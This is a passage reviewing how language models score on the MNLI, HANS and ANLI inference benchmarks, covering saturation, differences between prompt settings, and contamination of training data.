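The best prompted models in Talman and Chatzikyriakidis's study scored about 89% on MNLI, close to the 92% that an earlier study measured for crowdworkers, so the benchmark has little room to measure further improvement. It also cannot distinguish models that use cues in the dataset from models that don't need them.

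GPT-4 had saturated the lexical overlap part of HANS by 2024. With no examples in its prompt, it got 96.7% of the entailed pairs and all of the non-entailed pairs right. It got only 73.5% of the non-entailed subsequence pairs right, so those could still reveal a weakness. HANS has been public since 2019, and its pairs may well have entered the training data of later models. Generating new pairs from the same thirty templates would not fully solve this, since a model can learn the templates.

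Models' scores on ANLI still vary widely. In Talman and Chatzikyriakidis's tests, average scores ranged from 51.4% for OLMo 3 7B to 77.9% for Grok. In *The ROI of Small Examples*, Perez, Gabín and Parapar (2026) tested six older open models on the third round. Without examples, the models scored from 45.5 (Phi-4-mini) to 61.5 (Phi-4) on macro-F1, an average over the three labels that counts both missed and false answers. The best choice of examples added 2 to 7 points, but they chose it from many settings after seeing the results, so the real gain is probably smaller.

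Differences of a few points on ANLI mean little unless the prompts are the same. GPT-4o averaged 71.4% with no examples in Talman and Chatzikyriakidis's test, but 64.4% with eight examples in Honda and Oka's. A score of 100% is not a sensible target either. In one pair that Honda and Oka describe, GPT-4o concluded that a film was not in English because it had competed for the Academy Award for Best Foreign Language Film. Its answer differed from the official label, but the reasoning seems sound.

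Newly written pairs avoid the problem of leaked test data, and writing them in two styles lets researchers measure how much a cue raises a model's accuracy. Easy pairs can serve this purpose, but models score 93% or more on the intact pairs in Talman and Chatzikyriakidis's set, so it can hardly rank current models. The set will also become less reliable over time, because the pairs were private only until publication and can now end up in training data.
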